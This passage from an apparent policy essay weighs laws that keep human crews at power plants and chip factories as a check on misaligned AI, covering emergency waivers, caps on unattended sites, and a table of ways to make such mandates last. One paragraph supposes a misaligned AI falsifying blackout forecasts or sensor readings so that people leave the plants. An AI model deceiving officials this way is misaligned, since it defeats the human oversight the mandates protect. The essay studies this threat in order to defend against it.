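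If closing the plant for a week would probably kill five people, and running it without a crew would add some chance of a disaster that killed a million, closing it saves lives on average only if that added chance is greater than 1 in 200,000. Nobody can measure a risk that small for AI, so people who worry a lot about AI and people who do not will reach opposite answers, and both will have some reason for theirs.

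The law could avoid much of the conflict by treating one unattended plant differently from hundreds. A single unattended plant is of little use to a hostile AI, because the rest of the grid and the chip factories still stop when their workers leave. Letting one plant run unattended for a week to heat people's homes seems clearly right. The danger comes when most sites are unattended at the same time, so a law could allow individual exceptions but cap the share of plants using them at any time. In a nationwide epidemic, the cap would still force some painful choices.

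Officials who grant an exception should be able to check that the emergency is real. A misaligned AI that wanted people out of the plants could exaggerate a forecast of blackouts or falsify the readings behind it. Officials would need some evidence from people and instruments that did not depend on the computers that produced the forecast.

### Designs that might hold longer

Lawmakers could make a mandate harder to abandon in several ways, each of which costs something:

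| Design | How it would help | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install no automated substitute | Lifting the rule changes little until someone builds one | Years of lost savings, and no backup if the crew falls ill | The owner installs most of the equipment for remote monitoring |
| Hold regular manual drills | Workers keep their skills and find missing controls | Lower output during drills | Managers cancel drills to meet targets |
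| Attach compensating conditions to any waiver | The crew stays employed, licensed and in practice | Wages for people with little to do | The regulator accepts weaker conditions each time |
| Set an expiry date | Someone has to decide again | Uncertainty for the owner and the grid | Officials renew it routinely |
| Require approval by a second body | The official who wants the waiver cannot extend it alone | Delay in a real emergency | The second body defers to warnings of disaster |

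Keeping automatic control systems out of the plant would probably protect the mandate best, since it relies least on what officials do under pressure. A minister can suspend the rule in an afternoon, but installing and testing a new control system takes longer. This is also the most expensive option, because the owner would give up the savings from automation in every ordinary year. In an epidemic, the plant would have no automatic system to fall back on. Inspectors would also find the ban hard to enforce, because the motors and sensors that help a human operator are largely the ones a machine would use.

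Drills are cheap by comparison. A plant with two 12-hour shifts a day has about 60 shifts a month. If it ran one of them by hand and produced 20 percent less on that shift, it would lose about a third of 1 percent of its output. A 1,000-megawatt plant running all year and selling power at $50 a megawatt-hour would lose about $1.5 million a year. Drills would also benefit the owner, since a practiced crew could keep the plant going after a cyberattack. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise recommend tested procedures for switching to a fallback, human expertise, and backup systems that do not share the main system's weaknesses.

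Compensating conditions that required the full crew to stay employed and keep practicing would be the best protection against a long suspension. But they would defeat the purpose of a waiver meant to free operators for the army. A government that wanted those operators would have to lift the conditions too, which would at least make its intentions clear.

Expiry dates are easy to add but weak unless a second body has to approve each renewal. That body could be the legislature, or a regulator with its own inspectors. To avoid a dangerous delay, the law could let the senior operator depart from the rule for three days and require approval only after that. Courts would be a poor choice unless they had a strict deadline, as the long wait for a ruling on Michigan's Campbell coal plant showed.

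None of these designs deals with competition from abroad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, those that limit it least may end up with the most powerful economies. This pressure would vary by industry. A power plant serves the region around it and cannot easily move, and a port keeps much of its trade because of its location. But a chip company could build its next factory in a country without the mandate, so a rule for chip factories would probably need an agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips.
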